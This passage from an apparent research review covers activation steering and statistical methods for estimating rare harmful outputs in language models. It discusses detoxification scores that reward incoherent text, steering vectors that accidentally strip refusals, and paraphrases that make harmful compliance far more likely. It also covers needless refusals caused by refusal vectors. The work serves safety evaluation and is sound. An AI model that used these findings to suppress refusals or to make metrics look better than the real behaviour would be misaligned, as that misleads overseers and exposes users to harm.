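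On Granite at a strength of 2, the imprecise map left 36% less toxicity than the precise one, so it would have ranked as the better method on toxicity scores alone. Makarov noticed that its output was repetitive by measuring the share of four-word sequences in a continuation that are distinct. This share was about 0.9 for the simple vector at strengths of 2 and 3. For the imprecise map at a strength of 3, it was 0.53 on Gemma and 0.63 on Granite.

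Much of the damage did not show up in perplexity, because a repeated short phrase is easy to predict. On Gemma, median perplexity for the imprecise map improved from 7.0 to 6.5 as the strength rose from 2 to 3, even though the text became worse.

The same problem appears in protein language models, which write sequences of amino acids. In experiments on these models, both adding and subtracting the toxicity direction lowered toxicity. If the direction controlled toxicity, one of the two changes should have raised it, so damage to the sequences is the more likely cause. *Where Does Toxicity Live?* also attributes toxicity scores of zero to incoherent output. Reversing the steering vector would be an easy check for any detoxification method, because if toxicity falls in both directions, the method has probably just damaged the model.

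Conditional steering makes broken text harder to notice. The DSAS and GAPS experiments use perplexity on Wikipedia text to limit how much damage steering can do, but a good gate hardly steers on that text. A method could therefore turn every toxic continuation into nonsense and still pass this test. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues demonstrated steering by directing a model away from bananas instead of toxicity. With the simple vector and DSAS, the model continued a passage about a monkey eating bananas with garbled text about a numbered file, while its continuation of an unrelated story stayed fluent.

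Abdullaev and colleagues guard against this by also measuring perplexity on the generated text. On Gemma, perplexity was 6.25 with CHaRS and 6.24 without steering, so widespread collapse is unlikely there. This measure can still miss a few broken outputs or, as in Makarov's Gemma experiments, repetitive ones.

Repetition can also distort the unsteered baseline. Under greedy decoding, small models often get stuck in a loop. In one of Makarov's examples, the unsteered Gemma repeated that a man was "a complete idiot" and scored 0.925. Any change that breaks such a loop lowers the score, whether or not the model has become more polite. Makarov acknowledges that this may explain part of the measured reduction.

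Researchers can separate a drop in toxicity from a loss of coherence by also reporting the share of coherent outputs that exceed the toxicity threshold. Suppose a model writes 1,000 coherent outputs, and 50 exceed the threshold. After steering, 600 of 1,000 outputs are nonsense and score zero, and 24 of the 400 coherent ones exceed the threshold. The overall rate falls from 5% to 2.4%, but the rate among coherent outputs rises from 5% to 6%. A user who gets nonsense will probably try again. If every attempt carries the same risks, the first readable answer has a 6% chance of being toxic.

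The rate among coherent outputs can also mislead. If steering turned 40 of the 50 toxic outputs into nonsense and left the other 960 unchanged, this rate would fall from 5% to about 1%, even though none of those 40 prompts would have received a polite answer. A full report needs the share of coherent outputs as well as both exceedance rates. In their temperature tests, Howard and colleagues counted only coherent non-refusals but divided by all samples, so their rates can still fall because more of the text is incoherent.

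## Steering for other purposes and the loss of refusals

Developers also steer models for purposes unrelated to toxicity, such as making them answer in JSON, a structured format that other programs can read. This steering may make a model answer harmful requests it used to refuse, while its answers to ordinary prompts stay as polite as before. A test of average toxicity on ordinary prompts won't detect the change, because the model wasn't refusing those prompts before steering.

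### Why ordinary prompts may show nothing

Suppose that steering divides the odds of a refusal by 25 on every prompt. If the model used to refuse a harmful request 99% of the time, the odds of refusal fall from 99:1 to about 4:1, and it now answers 20% of the time instead of 1%. If it used to refuse an ordinary request 0.1% of the time, it now refuses 0.004% of the time. Users would hardly notice the second change, and would welcome it if they did.

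*Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026) explains how a vector for an unrelated purpose could weaken refusals. A weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state, w · h, separates harmful from harmless prompts with high accuracy. If refusals depend on such a sum, adding αv to the hidden state changes the sum by α(w · v), whatever the prompt. A formatting vector leaves the sum unchanged only if w · v is zero. The argument doesn't determine the sign of w · v, so a formatting vector could also strengthen refusals.

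Steering for other purposes weakened refusals in experiments by Xiong and colleagues. They steered three open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), once to answer harmless requests more willingly and once to write JSON. Both kinds of steering worked as intended on all three models, but both also made every model answer more of 400 plainly worded harmful requests, in the worst case by more than 30 percentage points. The increases were largest for the willingness vector, which isn't surprising, since it came from contrasting compliant answers with refusals. The JSON result is more worrying because that vector had no connection with refusing.

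Xiong and colleagues also compared the token probabilities of the steered and unsteered models along 125 harmful answers written by another model. The probabilities differed most over the first few tokens and quickly became similar after that, which fits the idea that whether a model refuses is determined early in its response.

*Safety of Latent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a similar loss of refusals from training instead of steering. The study trained a communication link between models on harmless tasks only and left the receiving model unchanged. The receiving model's probability of opening with a refusal fell from 0.82 on its own to 0.29 with the link. Forcing it to start with five tokens of a refusal cut its compliance score from 31.1% to 0%, so it could still refuse but was less likely to start. The paper suggests that training on harmless tasks rewards openings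 that complete the task and does nothing to preserve refusals. The same could happen when a developer chooses a steering vector only for its usefulness.

Steering towards a personality trait can also make a model refuse fewer harmful requests. In *OPIUM*, Aravindan, Rastogi and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen2.5-7B towards corrigibility, a willingness to accept correction or shutdown. The share of harmful requests it answered rose from 28.7% to 45.0%.

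### SteeringSafety and entanglement

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, measured side effects like these across 18 datasets and nine kinds of behaviour. They steered five of the nine:

- refusal, which they suppressed on purpose to test how robust it was
- intrinsic hallucination, where an answer contradicts the text supplied with the question
- extrinsic hallucination, where an answer makes unsupported claims
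- explicit bias, measured by whether the model agrees with toxic statements about demographic groups
- implicit bias, measured by stereotyped answers to multiple-choice questions

In the main experiments, they measured the other four without steering them: reasoning, honesty and factual accuracy, moral and political judgement, and social behaviours such as sycophancy (uncritical agreement with the user).

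Siu and colleagues call unintended changes in other behaviours entanglement. If y is the unsteered score on a dataset, y′ is the steered score, and n is the number of datasets outside the steered behaviour, then

entanglement = √[(1 / n) × Σ (y′ − y)²]

They define effectiveness as the average of (y′ − y) / (1 − y) over the datasets for the steered behaviour, where y is the score without steering, y′ is the score with steering, and 1 is the maximum score. The fraction measures how much of the possible improvement steering achieves. Dividing effectiveness by entanglement gives a ratio for comparing methods.

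The benchmark includes five methods. DIM and ACE remove the part of the hidden state that is along a difference-in-means vector, and ACE then sets that part to a baseline level. CAA adds such a vector. PCA and LAT add a vector along which the hidden states, or the differences between them, vary most. The table gives the ratio for each method.

| Purpose of steering | Model | ACE | DIM | CAA | PCA | LAT |
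|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressing refusal | Gemma-2-2B | 5.96 | none | 0.00 | −0.25 | −0.73 |
| Suppressing refusal | Llama-3.1-8B | 7.91 | 6.70 | 0.90 | 0.54 | −0.29 |
| Suppressing refusal | Qwen2.5-7B | 9.68 | 4.62 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| Reducing hallucination | Gemma-2-2B | −0.96 | −0.66 | 0.04 | −0.79 | −0.31 |
| Reducing hallucination | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.79 | 1.76 | 0.20 |
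| Reducing hallucination | Qwen2.5-7B | 1.20 | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Reducing bias | Gemma-2-2B | 2.00 | 5.22 | −0.41 | 1.77 | 7.05 |
| Reducing bias | Llama-3.1-8B | 4.19 | 5.61 | 4.26 | 2.13 | 1.42 |
| Reducing bias | Qwen2.5-7B | 2.15 | 6.88 | −0.05 | 5.31 | 8.37 |

No method was best for everything. A high ratio for suppressing refusal is bad for safety because it means the method removed refusals with few other changes that might reveal the steering. The high ratios for bias are partly due to small side effects, since every method covered less than 20% of the remaining distance on bias.

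The next table gives the average entanglement in percentage points, leaving out the dataset on political views.

| Steered behaviour | Refusal | Social behaviours | Moral judgement | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | (target) | 12.9 | 9.7 | 0.9 |
| Hallucination | 0.8 | 4.2 | 6.9 | 1.1 |
| Bias | 0.7 | 3.7 | 3.4 | 0.8 |

Steering against hallucination or bias changed refusals by less than one point on average, and some changes were improvements. Each of the two averages combines 30 runs (three models, five methods and two steering targets), so the share of harmful requests answered can't have changed by much more than four points in any single run. These changes are far smaller than those in Xiong and colleagues' experiments and suggest that steering for another purpose doesn't have to weaken refusals.

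However, a small absolute change can be a large proportional one. The unsteered models answered less than 5% of the harmful requests, so a rise of four percentage points could triple the number of harmful answers. Siu and colleagues chose absolute changes to avoid inflating changes of little practical importance, which is reasonable for most of their datasets but less so for rare harms.

Such a rise is even harder to see in the combined entanglement score. Suppose steering changes the scores on 13 datasets by three points each, and a 14th dataset measures the share of harmful requests answered. If that share doesn't change, entanglement is 2.9 points. If it rises from 1% to 6%, entanglement is still only 3.2 points.

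In the standard setting, Siu and colleagues also discarded any steering that changed the model's next-token probabilities too much on ordinary instructions. This check seems to partly protect refusals. When they tried to suppress refusals in Llama with PCA, the model answered 7% of harmful validation requests with the check and 52% without it. With LAT, it answered 1% with the check and 58% without it. However, a vector can pass the check and still remove refusals, as DIM's did on Llama, which then answered about 80% of the requests.

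The clearest case of accidental damage occurred in a setting without the check. Siu and colleagues steered Llama against intrinsic hallucination, using a gate that was supposed to switch steering on only for relevant prompts. The steering left the model "partially jailbroken", more explicitly biased and less accurate on moral questions. They had calibrated the gate against ordinary instructions, so it may have switched steering on for harmful requests too.

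Models that refused fewer harmful requests didn't always express more toxic opinions. When Siu and colleagues suppressed refusals, Llama's explicit bias became much worse, but Qwen's hardly changed. The bias test only records whether the model agrees with a statement, so it doesn't measure how toxic the models' longer answers were.

### How the mix of test prompts changes the result

Suppose 0.1% of the requests a model receives are harmful, and steering makes it answer 20% of them instead of 1%. Out of 100,000 requests, 100 are harmful, so the number of harmful answers rises from 1 to 20. Even if every harmful answer scores 1 for toxicity and every refusal scores 0, the mean rises by only 19 / 100,000, or 0.00019.

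If a harmful answer scores 0.80 and a refusal scores 0.01, replacing refusals with harmful answers raises the overall mean by 0.00015. If steering also lowered the average score of ordinary answers by 0.0002, perhaps because JSON leaves less room for conversational remarks, the overall mean would fall even though harmful answers became 20 times as common.

The table below shows how the same change in the model affects the expected number of harmful answers in tests of 1,000 prompts with different shares of harmful requests.

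| Harmful share of the test | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after | Rise in mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.00015 |
| 10% | 1 | 20 | 0.015 |
| 50% | 5 | 100 | 0.075 |
| 100% | 10 | 200 | 0.15 |

A test of 1,000 requests drawn from this traffic would probably produce no harmful answers before or after steering. A test of 1,000 harmful requests would make the change obvious. A developer can then multiply the 20% rate by the harmful share of traffic (0.1%) to estimate an overall rate of 0.02%. This estimate is reliable only if the developer knows that share and the test requests resemble the harmful requests that users send.

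Combining harmful and harmless prompts into one accuracy figure can make the loss of refusals look like progress. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports overall accuracy, counting refusals of harmful prompts and answers to harmless ones as correct, but also gives the refusal rate for each group. Suppose steering reduces refusals of harmless requests from 2% to zero, as Xiong and colleagues' willingness vector did for Llama-3-8B in a sample of 100. If it also raises the share of harmful requests answered from 1% to 20%, accuracy improves by almost two percentage points on the traffic above but drops by 8.5 points on a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests.

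### Prompt sets, judges and models

The measured rate also depends on which harmful requests a test contains and which model judges the answers. Unsteered Qwen2.5-7B answered less than 5% of the harmful requests in SteeringSafety, but 28.7% of those in Aravindan and colleagues' test. The two tests used different prompt collections and judge models, and either difference could explain the gap.

Judges can disagree even about the same model on the same benchmark. In one of Xiong and colleagues' tests, unsteered Llama-3-8B refused 25% of harmful requests according to one judge and 86% according to another. After steering for willingness, the figures fell to 11% and 30%, drops of 14 and 56 points. The judge in SteeringSafety seems more reliable, as it agreed with human labels on 96 of 100 sampled outputs.

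Siu and colleagues generated one answer per prompt at temperature zero and stopped after 64 tokens. This method, like greedy decoding in Angell and colleagues' tests, can miss harmful answers that appear only in repeated samples, so an average entanglement of less than one point on refusals doesn't rule out a large increase in query risk. The three experiments on steering for other purposes used only open-weight models with about eight billion parameters or fewer, so it is unclear how well the results carry over to larger models.

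### Vectors that preserve or strengthen refusals

Including harmful requests when building the vector can prevent most of the increase in harmful answers. Xiong and colleagues made a second willingness vector for Llama-3-8B from examples that paired harmless instructions with answers and harmful requests with refusals. With this vector, the model answered 5% of harmful requests, compared with 4% without steering and 36% with the original vector in the same test. It still refused fewer harmless requests than the unsteered model (1% against 2%).

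Aravindan and colleagues instead repair an existing vector. Their method, OPIUM, adjusts the vector until the hidden states at a later layer resemble those of the steered model on harmless prompts and those of the unsteered model on harmful ones. It needs only 32 prompts of each kind. With the repaired vectors, models still showed the intended trait and answered harmful requests about as often as the unsteered models, or less often. Removing the part of the vector along the refusal direction didn't fully restore refusals on Qwen. OPIUM has to be run again for every new vector, and it may fail if the intended behaviour and the side effect are hard to separate.

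A steering vector can also make a model refuse more often. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) found that adding refusal directions generally raised refusal rates on prompts that the models otherwise accept, most strongly in Llama models and least in Gemma. These extra refusals are unwanted. Siu and colleagues left this kind of steering out of their benchmark because earlier work had found that it makes models refuse everything.

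Aravindan and colleagues found less extreme results. They tested a plain refusal vector and a version repaired with OPIUM on 320 harmful requests and on 318 harmless ones from a collection designed to provoke unnecessary refusals.

| Model | Steering | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests fully answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 32.5% | 56.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Refusal vector | 14.1% | 38.4% |
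| Qwen2.5-7B | Repaired vector | 27.5% | 61.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 25.3% | 43.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Refusal vector | 15.3% | 39.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Repaired vector | 20.3% | 41.0% |

The plain vector more than halved harmful answers on Qwen, but the model also fully answered far fewer harmless requests. The repaired vector eliminated that drop in full answers but lost most of the reduction in harmful ones. On Llama, the plain vector cut harmful answers by ten points and full answers to harmless requests by about five. The drop in full answers is probably smaller in ordinary use, because few everyday requests look as suspicious as the ones in this test. Average toxicity would not show the drop at all, since an unnecessary refusal usually gets a low toxicity score.

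## Estimating and forecasting rare harmful outputs

A test of 1,000 ordinary requests can produce no harmful answers even after a change that makes such answers 20 times as common. Researchers have looked for ways to measure very low rates without generating millions of outputs, and to predict how bad the worst prompts will be once a model has many users. They have mostly tested these methods on harmful requests, but the same methods work for any event that a scorer can detect, such as a toxicity score above 0.9.

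### The cost of plain sampling

If the true rate of harmful outputs is p, a test of n independent outputs contains none with probability (1 − p)^n. This probability falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because ln 0.05 is about −3. A test that finds no harmful outputs in 1,000 therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about 0.3%. A service that produces one billion outputs a day could still produce up to about three million harmful ones daily.

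The bound is weaker when outputs share prompts. A test with 25 completions for each of 100 prompts has 2,500 outputs, which would give a bound of 0.12% if they were independent. But if some prompts always lead to harm and the rest never do, repeated completions add no information, and the bound is 3%.

Comparing a model before and after steering takes more outputs still. For a test at the 5% significance level with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between rates p₁ and p₂, the number of outputs needed in each condition is about

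n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

| Change in the rate | Outputs needed per condition |
|---|---|
| 1% to 2% | 2,300 |
| 0.1% to 0.2% | 23,500 |
| 0.01% to 0.02% | 235,000 |

Detecting the fall in the mean score takes far fewer outputs. In constructed case 1, where severe outputs doubled from 1% to 2%, the same formula gives roughly 100 outputs per condition when the variances of the scores replace the p(1 − p) terms. A researcher with 500 outputs per condition would almost certainly detect the fall in the mean, but would have only about a 25% chance of detecting the rise in severe outputs.

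Estimating a single low rate also takes many samples. The relative standard error is about 1/√(np), where n is the number of samples and p is the rate, so a relative error of 10% requires about 100 harmful outputs. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, suggest on the order of a million samples for an event with a probability of one in 100,000. That would yield about ten harmful outputs and a relative error of about 32%.

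### Importance sampling with a steered copy

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied a simpler case, in which the model always picks the most probable token and only the prompt is random. They asked how often a prompt from a precisely specified distribution leads to one particular token. One of their approaches is importance sampling, an old technique for estimating rare events. It draws prompts from a distribution under which the token is more common, then corrects for the difference between the two distributions.

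Angell and colleagues apply the technique to whole responses. They keep the prompt fixed and sample from a copy of the model that activation steering has made more likely to answer harmfully. Let p(x) be the probability of response x under the original model and q(x) its probability under the steered copy, called the proposal. Let h(x) be 1 if a judge model finds the response harmful and 0 otherwise. The query risk is then

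r = Σ p(x) h(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x) / q(x)] × h(x)

The right-hand side is an average over responses from the proposal, in which each harmful response counts with a weight w(x) = p(x) / q(x). With k sampled responses, the estimate is

(1 / k) × Σ w(xᵢ) h(xᵢ)

The program can calculate the weights exactly, because each model assigns a probability to every token and the probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities. The estimate is correct on average as long as the proposal can produce every harmful response that the original model can.

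In an idealised example, the original model answers a request harmfully once in 10,000 times and the proposal does so 20% of the time. Every harmful response has the same weight, 0.0001 / 0.2 = 0.0005. Out of 500 responses from the proposal, about 100 are harmful, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0005 / 500 = 0.0001. Only the number of harmful responses varies between samples, so the relative standard error is √(0.8 / 100), or about 9%. Sampling from the original model would need about 1.25 million responses for the same precision, 2,500 times as many.

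In practice, the weights are unequal because each is a product of many token-level ratios. If a harmful response has 200 tokens and p/q varies independently by about 15% from token to token, the saving falls from a factor of 2,500 to about 20, because a few responses with large weights dominate the estimate.

Angell and colleagues reduce this variation in two ways. They can mix the models at every token, using the probability (1 − m) × q + m × p, where m is the share given to the original model. Each token's ratio is then at most 1/m, or 4 when m = 0.25. They can also take only the first tokens from the steered copy and let the original model finish the response, so every later token has a ratio of exactly 1. If the switch came after ten tokens in the example above and the harmful share stayed at 20%, the saving would be about 1,900 times. However, the original model may return to a refusal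 after the switch, which would lower the harmful share.

The steering strength, the mixing share and the switching point all have to be chosen. An ideal proposal would produce only harmful responses, in the same proportions as the original model. Every weight would then equal the query risk, and a single response would give the exact answer. Nobody can sample from such a proposal without already knowing which responses are harmful, so Angell and colleagues look for the closest available one. They draw responses from a random mixture of settings and compute, for each candidate setting,

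loss = −(1 / k) × Σ w(xᵢ) h(xᵢ) log q(xᵢ)

where the weights are relative to that mixture and q is the candidate. The loss, a form of cross-entropy, is lowest for the setting that makes the sampled harmful responses most probable, with more importance given to those typical of the original model. Steering harder produces more harmful responses, but they resemble the original model's less. Angell and colleagues used 10% of their requests to choose one setting per model. With 500 samples, the chosen setting had a smaller error than the alternatives they compared on every model.

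### The measured gain of 10 to 20 times

The main test used the same 313 StrongREJECT requests and five models as the comparison of greedy decoding with 10,000 samples. Estimates from 1,000 responses drawn from the proposal mostly agreed with estimates from 10,000 plain samples. Angell and colleagues put the overall gain at 10 to 20 times and report that 500 samples are enough to estimate risks of around one in 10,000.

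This is far below 2,500 times, partly because of the uneven weights and partly because of the test itself. A method that matches a 10,000-sample reference with 500 to 1,000 samples uses, by definition, 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The reference is also too noisy to show a much larger gain. If it contains ten harmful responses, the estimated risk is 0.1%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.05% to 0.18%. If it contains one, the upper end of the interval is more than 200 times the lower end.

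The gain also depends on how rare the harm is. For a request with a 5% risk, even the idealised proposal would save less than a factor of five. Larger savings should be possible for the rarest risks, but those risks are the hardest to check. Angell and colleagues excluded requests with no harmful response in the reference sample from the comparison, so the test doesn't show how accurate the method is for them.

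Importance sampling can also fail without warning in the data. Suppose half of the one-in-10,000 risk comes from crude instructions, which the proposal produces 20% of the time, and half from veiled threats, which it produces only once in 100,000 responses. A sample of 500 responses will contain no veiled threats 99.5% of the time, and the estimate will then be about half the true risk, with a small standard error. In the other 0.5% of cases, a single threat with a weight of 5 will push the estimate to about 100 times the true risk. The method is correct on average, but a single run will almost always give an estimate that is too low.

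Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, regard this as a general limitation, because building a proposal that covers every kind of failure usually requires knowing where the failures are. For toxicity, a copy steered to refuse less may be a poor proposal, because it would comply with more harmful requests but not necessarily produce more insults in reply to ordinary ones.

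Angell and colleagues tried importance sampling on harmless prompts, with proposals steered towards sycophancy or hallucination. They used 20 leading questions for each trait and counted a response only if the judge found it coherent and an example of the trait. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and it helped more with sycophancy, the rarer trait.

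The method could also help test whether steering has increased a model's risk. Researchers can weight the same responses from one proposal twice, once with the unsteered model's probabilities and once with the steered model's. Any quirks of the sample would then affect both estimates, which should make the difference between them more precise. Angell and colleagues estimated the risk only for unsteered models, so this use still needs testing. The method also requires access to the model's weights, which outside researchers don't have for most commercial models.

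### Sampling without a proposal

Liu and colleagues' method, Weighted Ensemble, generates every token with the original model. It writes many partial responses in parallel and pauses at set points to group them by how likely they seem to end in the rare event. It then copies responses in promising groups and drops some from crowded ones, while keeping each group's total weight the same.

For example, 1,000 partial responses might include ten that seem to be turning abusive. The program replaces these ten, which have a combined weight of 0.01, with 500 copies that each have a weight of 0.00002, and keeps 500 of the others. If 50 of the copies end in severe abuse and none of the other responses do, the estimated rate is 50 × 0.00002 = 0.1%. Plain sampling would have continued only the original ten and probably found one case.

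Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average however the program forms the groups, though poor grouping makes it less precise. They used the model's internal activations as the early signal and report better efficiency than existing approaches on small and large models. The gain should be small for a threat that is worded politely until its last words, because the program would have no early signal to copy it.

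Weighted Ensemble also suits toxicity scores because researchers can change the threshold afterwards and reuse the same responses, whereas a proposal built to produce scores above 0.5 might rarely reach 0.9. *Weighted Ensemble* borrows from physics simulations, as does *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), which extends Wu and Hilton's work with a related technique called adaptive multilevel splitting.

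### Extrapolating from a less safe model

In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), Pernice and Aranguri estimate rare risks by extrapolation. Their method, Logit Path Extrapolation, needs a second version of the model that refuses less often. It blends the raw token scores of the two versions:

z = λ × z(original) + (1 − λ) × z(less safe)

Pernice and Aranguri use a blended model that is identical to the original model at λ = 1. They measure how often it complies with a harmful request at values of λ where compliance is common enough to observe. They found that once the compliance rate is below 50%, its logarithm falls roughly in a straight line as λ rises. They fit that line and extend it to λ = 1 to estimate the original model's compliance rate.

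If the blended model complied 30% of the time at λ = 0.5, 3% at 0.7 and 0.3% at 0.9, extending a straight line through the logarithms of these rates to λ = 1 would give about 0.09% for the original model. Each measured rate is higher than the original model's, so researchers need fewer responses to estimate it.

Pernice and Aranguri tested Logit Path Extrapolation on Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, with 200 harmful prompts from the HarmBench benchmark. They kept the prompts that the model never complied with in 100 responses, and split them by whether it complied at least once in 100,000. They then measured how well each method separated the two groups. Logit Path Extrapolation matched plain sampling while using up to 30 times fewer responses, and it did better than importance sampling.

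The 30-times figure is for sorting prompts into riskier and safer groups. A method can sort well even if all its estimates are ten times too high, so the figure isn't comparable with the 10 to 20 times that Angell and colleagues found for estimated rates. The test also used a basic version of importance sampling, with the less safe model as the proposal and no mixing or optimisation of it. The optimised version might have done better.

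The larger concern is that the straight line is an empirical pattern, with no proof that it continues. If the rate in the example fell twice as steeply between λ = 0.9 and λ = 1, the true value would be 0.03%, a third of the estimate. Sampling more responses would not correct this error, although it does eventually correct the error in importance sampling.

The procedure may also overestimate low rates slightly. Pernice and Aranguri stop adding points to the fit when they reach a λ at which no response complies. If the true rate at that λ is 0.5% and they draw 100 responses, they will see at least one compliant response 39% of the time, and the measured rate will then be at least 1%. Low-rate points therefore tend to enter the fit when their measured rates are too high, which flattens the line.

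Like Angell and colleagues, they estimate the risk for a single prompt. But a user may word the same request differently, and the model's answer to that wording matters a great deal.

### How rewording a request changes its risk

Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 StrongREJECT requests. They asked for plain rewording, with no attempt to get around refusals. They then used importance sampling to estimate the risk for each version. The table shows the results for two requests, one about making someone feel inferior because of their gender and one about spreading xenophobic attitudes.

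| Request | Model | Risk with original wording | Highest risk among 25 paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Phi-4 | 5.0 × 10⁻¹² | 0.15% |
| Gender | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.14% |
| Gender | Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 14% |
| Xenophobia | Phi-4 | 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 19% |
| Xenophobia | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 28% |
| Xenophobia | Qwen2.5-7B | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 45% |

The smallest estimates are hard to trust as exact values, because nobody could check a risk of 5 × 10⁻¹² by plain sampling. Picking the highest of 25 noisy estimates also tends to overstate the risk. However, Angell and colleagues checked the high-risk paraphrases with new plain samples. When they sampled 100 responses per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful response to 11% of requests in their original wording and to 61% in their riskiest paraphrase. The share rose from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B.

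Some paraphrases may have changed more than the wording. One original request is for help disputing a credit card charge to trick a shop, while its paraphrase leaves out the word "trick" and is about how to proceed legally. Helping with the paraphrase may not do the same harm. But Angell and colleagues consider the paraphrases generally equivalent, and a few softened requests seem unlikely to explain differences this large.

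One risky wording of a request can account for almost all of the average risk. If 25 versions of a request each have a risk of one in ten million and a 26th has a risk of 28%, the average is about 1%. A researcher who tested steering on only one of the safe versions would measure a negligible risk before and after, even if steering had doubled or halved the average risk.

### The worst prompt among many

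Users send many different prompts, so a developer may want to know how risky the worst of them will be. Let F(τ) be the share of prompts whose query risk is at most τ. If n new prompts come independently from the same distribution, the probability that at least one has a risk above τ is

1 − F(τ)^n

If one prompt in 10,000 has a risk above 50% of producing a harmful output, a random sample of 1,000 prompts has about a 10% chance of including at least one such prompt. The chance rises to 63% for 10,000 prompts and almost 100% for 100,000.

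The risk of the worst prompt differs from the probability of getting at least one harmful output. If 10,000 prompts each have a 0.01% risk and users send each prompt once, the worst prompt's risk is 0.01%, but there is a 63% chance that at least one answer is harmful.

Angell and colleagues estimated F from 30% of the 7,725 paraphrases and used it to predict the worst risk among the rest. The predictions were reliable at several thresholds. But a random split puts paraphrases of the same request on both sides, so most of the "unseen" prompts were new wordings of requests already in the evaluation set, which is an easier test than entirely new requests. The measured F also can't be used to predict any risk higher than the highest one in the evaluation set, because it gives such risks a probability of zero for every n.

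Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, go beyond the observed maximum with extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. They convert each query risk r to a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln r)

The score has no upper or lower limit. Under fairly general conditions, the share of prompts above a high score falls roughly exponentially as the score rises, so its logarithm follows a straight line:

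ln(share of prompts with a score above ψ) = aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the evaluation set. To forecast the worst of n prompts, they set the share to 1/n and solve for the score:

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b) / a

In terms of the risk itself, −ln r shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose that the riskiest one in 100 prompts has a risk of at least 0.01%, and the riskiest one in 1,000 has a risk of at least 0.1%. Then −ln r falls from 9.2 to 6.9, a factor of 0.75. A line through these two points gives the following forecast:

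| Number of prompts | Risk of the worst prompt |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% (measured) |
| 1,000 | 0.1% (measured) |
| 10,000 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 5.4% |

The forecast is sensitive to chance. If the top prompt in the evaluation set had a risk of 0.2% instead of 0.1%, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would rise from 2.1% to 5.9%. Fitting ten points instead of two reduces this sensitivity, but ten is still few. The forecast also isn't an upper bound. Schwarzer and Niekum calculate that when n is large, the worst of n prompts exceeds the true one-in-n level about 63% of the time.

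### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues generated up to 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They used evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst risk among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts, so the longest forecasts covered almost three orders of magnitude. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base versions.

The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk 72% of the time. On average they were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fitted a normal curve to all the scores. If the 72% and the 1.7 cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method, which is an important advantage in a safety test.

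For most of these experiments, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, or of a key word within it, instead of how often a model gave a harmful answer. The model can calculate this probability in a single pass, whereas repeated sampling would have taken too much compute. But the probability of a fixed sentence leaves out the many other ways the model might express the same information. This proxy would be even less suitable for toxicity, since no single insult can represent the others.

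In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled at least 100 responses to each of 10,000 prompts and counted those containing the key word. The forecasts of the worst risk were off by an average of 0.17 orders of magnitude. This is encouraging, but the experiment covered only topics where the highest risk among 100 prompts was below 50%, and a response can contain the key word without giving useful instructions. Angell and colleagues suggest that estimates from importance sampling could replace both proxies.

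Schwarzer and Niekum analysed the errors mathematically and found that the method tends to overestimate risk when the straight line fits well, but underestimates it when the evaluation set misses a rare group of very risky prompts. Suppose one prompt in 5,000 belongs to a group with a 50% risk. An evaluation set of 1,000 prompts has an 82% chance of containing none of them. The forecast for 100,000 prompts might then be the 2.1% in the table, even though about 20 of those prompts would have a 50% risk.

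They also examined several scores on WildChat-1M, a large set of chatbot conversations, including the output of a toxicity classifier. The tails differed greatly in shape from one score to another and with the size of the evaluation set. A line that works for one scorer may therefore fail for another. Whether a tail index can reliably describe such differences is a separate problem.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training models so that their worst failures become easier to forecast. The simplest form of this training often made models more predictable by making them worse, so the researchers blocked any update that would raise a task's risk. With that restriction, forecasts improved substantially in two small experiments, one with a language model guarding a password and the other with a program navigating a grid.

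### When deployment prompts or steering change

The forecast relies on evaluation and deployment prompts coming from the same distribution, and Jones and colleagues did not test cases where the distributions differ. Suppose the evaluation prompts contained no jailbreaks, but after release one prompt in 1,000 is a new jailbreak with a 50% risk. About 100 of every 100,000 prompts would then carry that risk, but the forecast would still be 2.1%. A larger evaluation set from the old distribution wouldn't help. Jones and colleagues suggest getting realistic prompts from past traffic or a small trial release, but acknowledge that attackers may adapt to the model.

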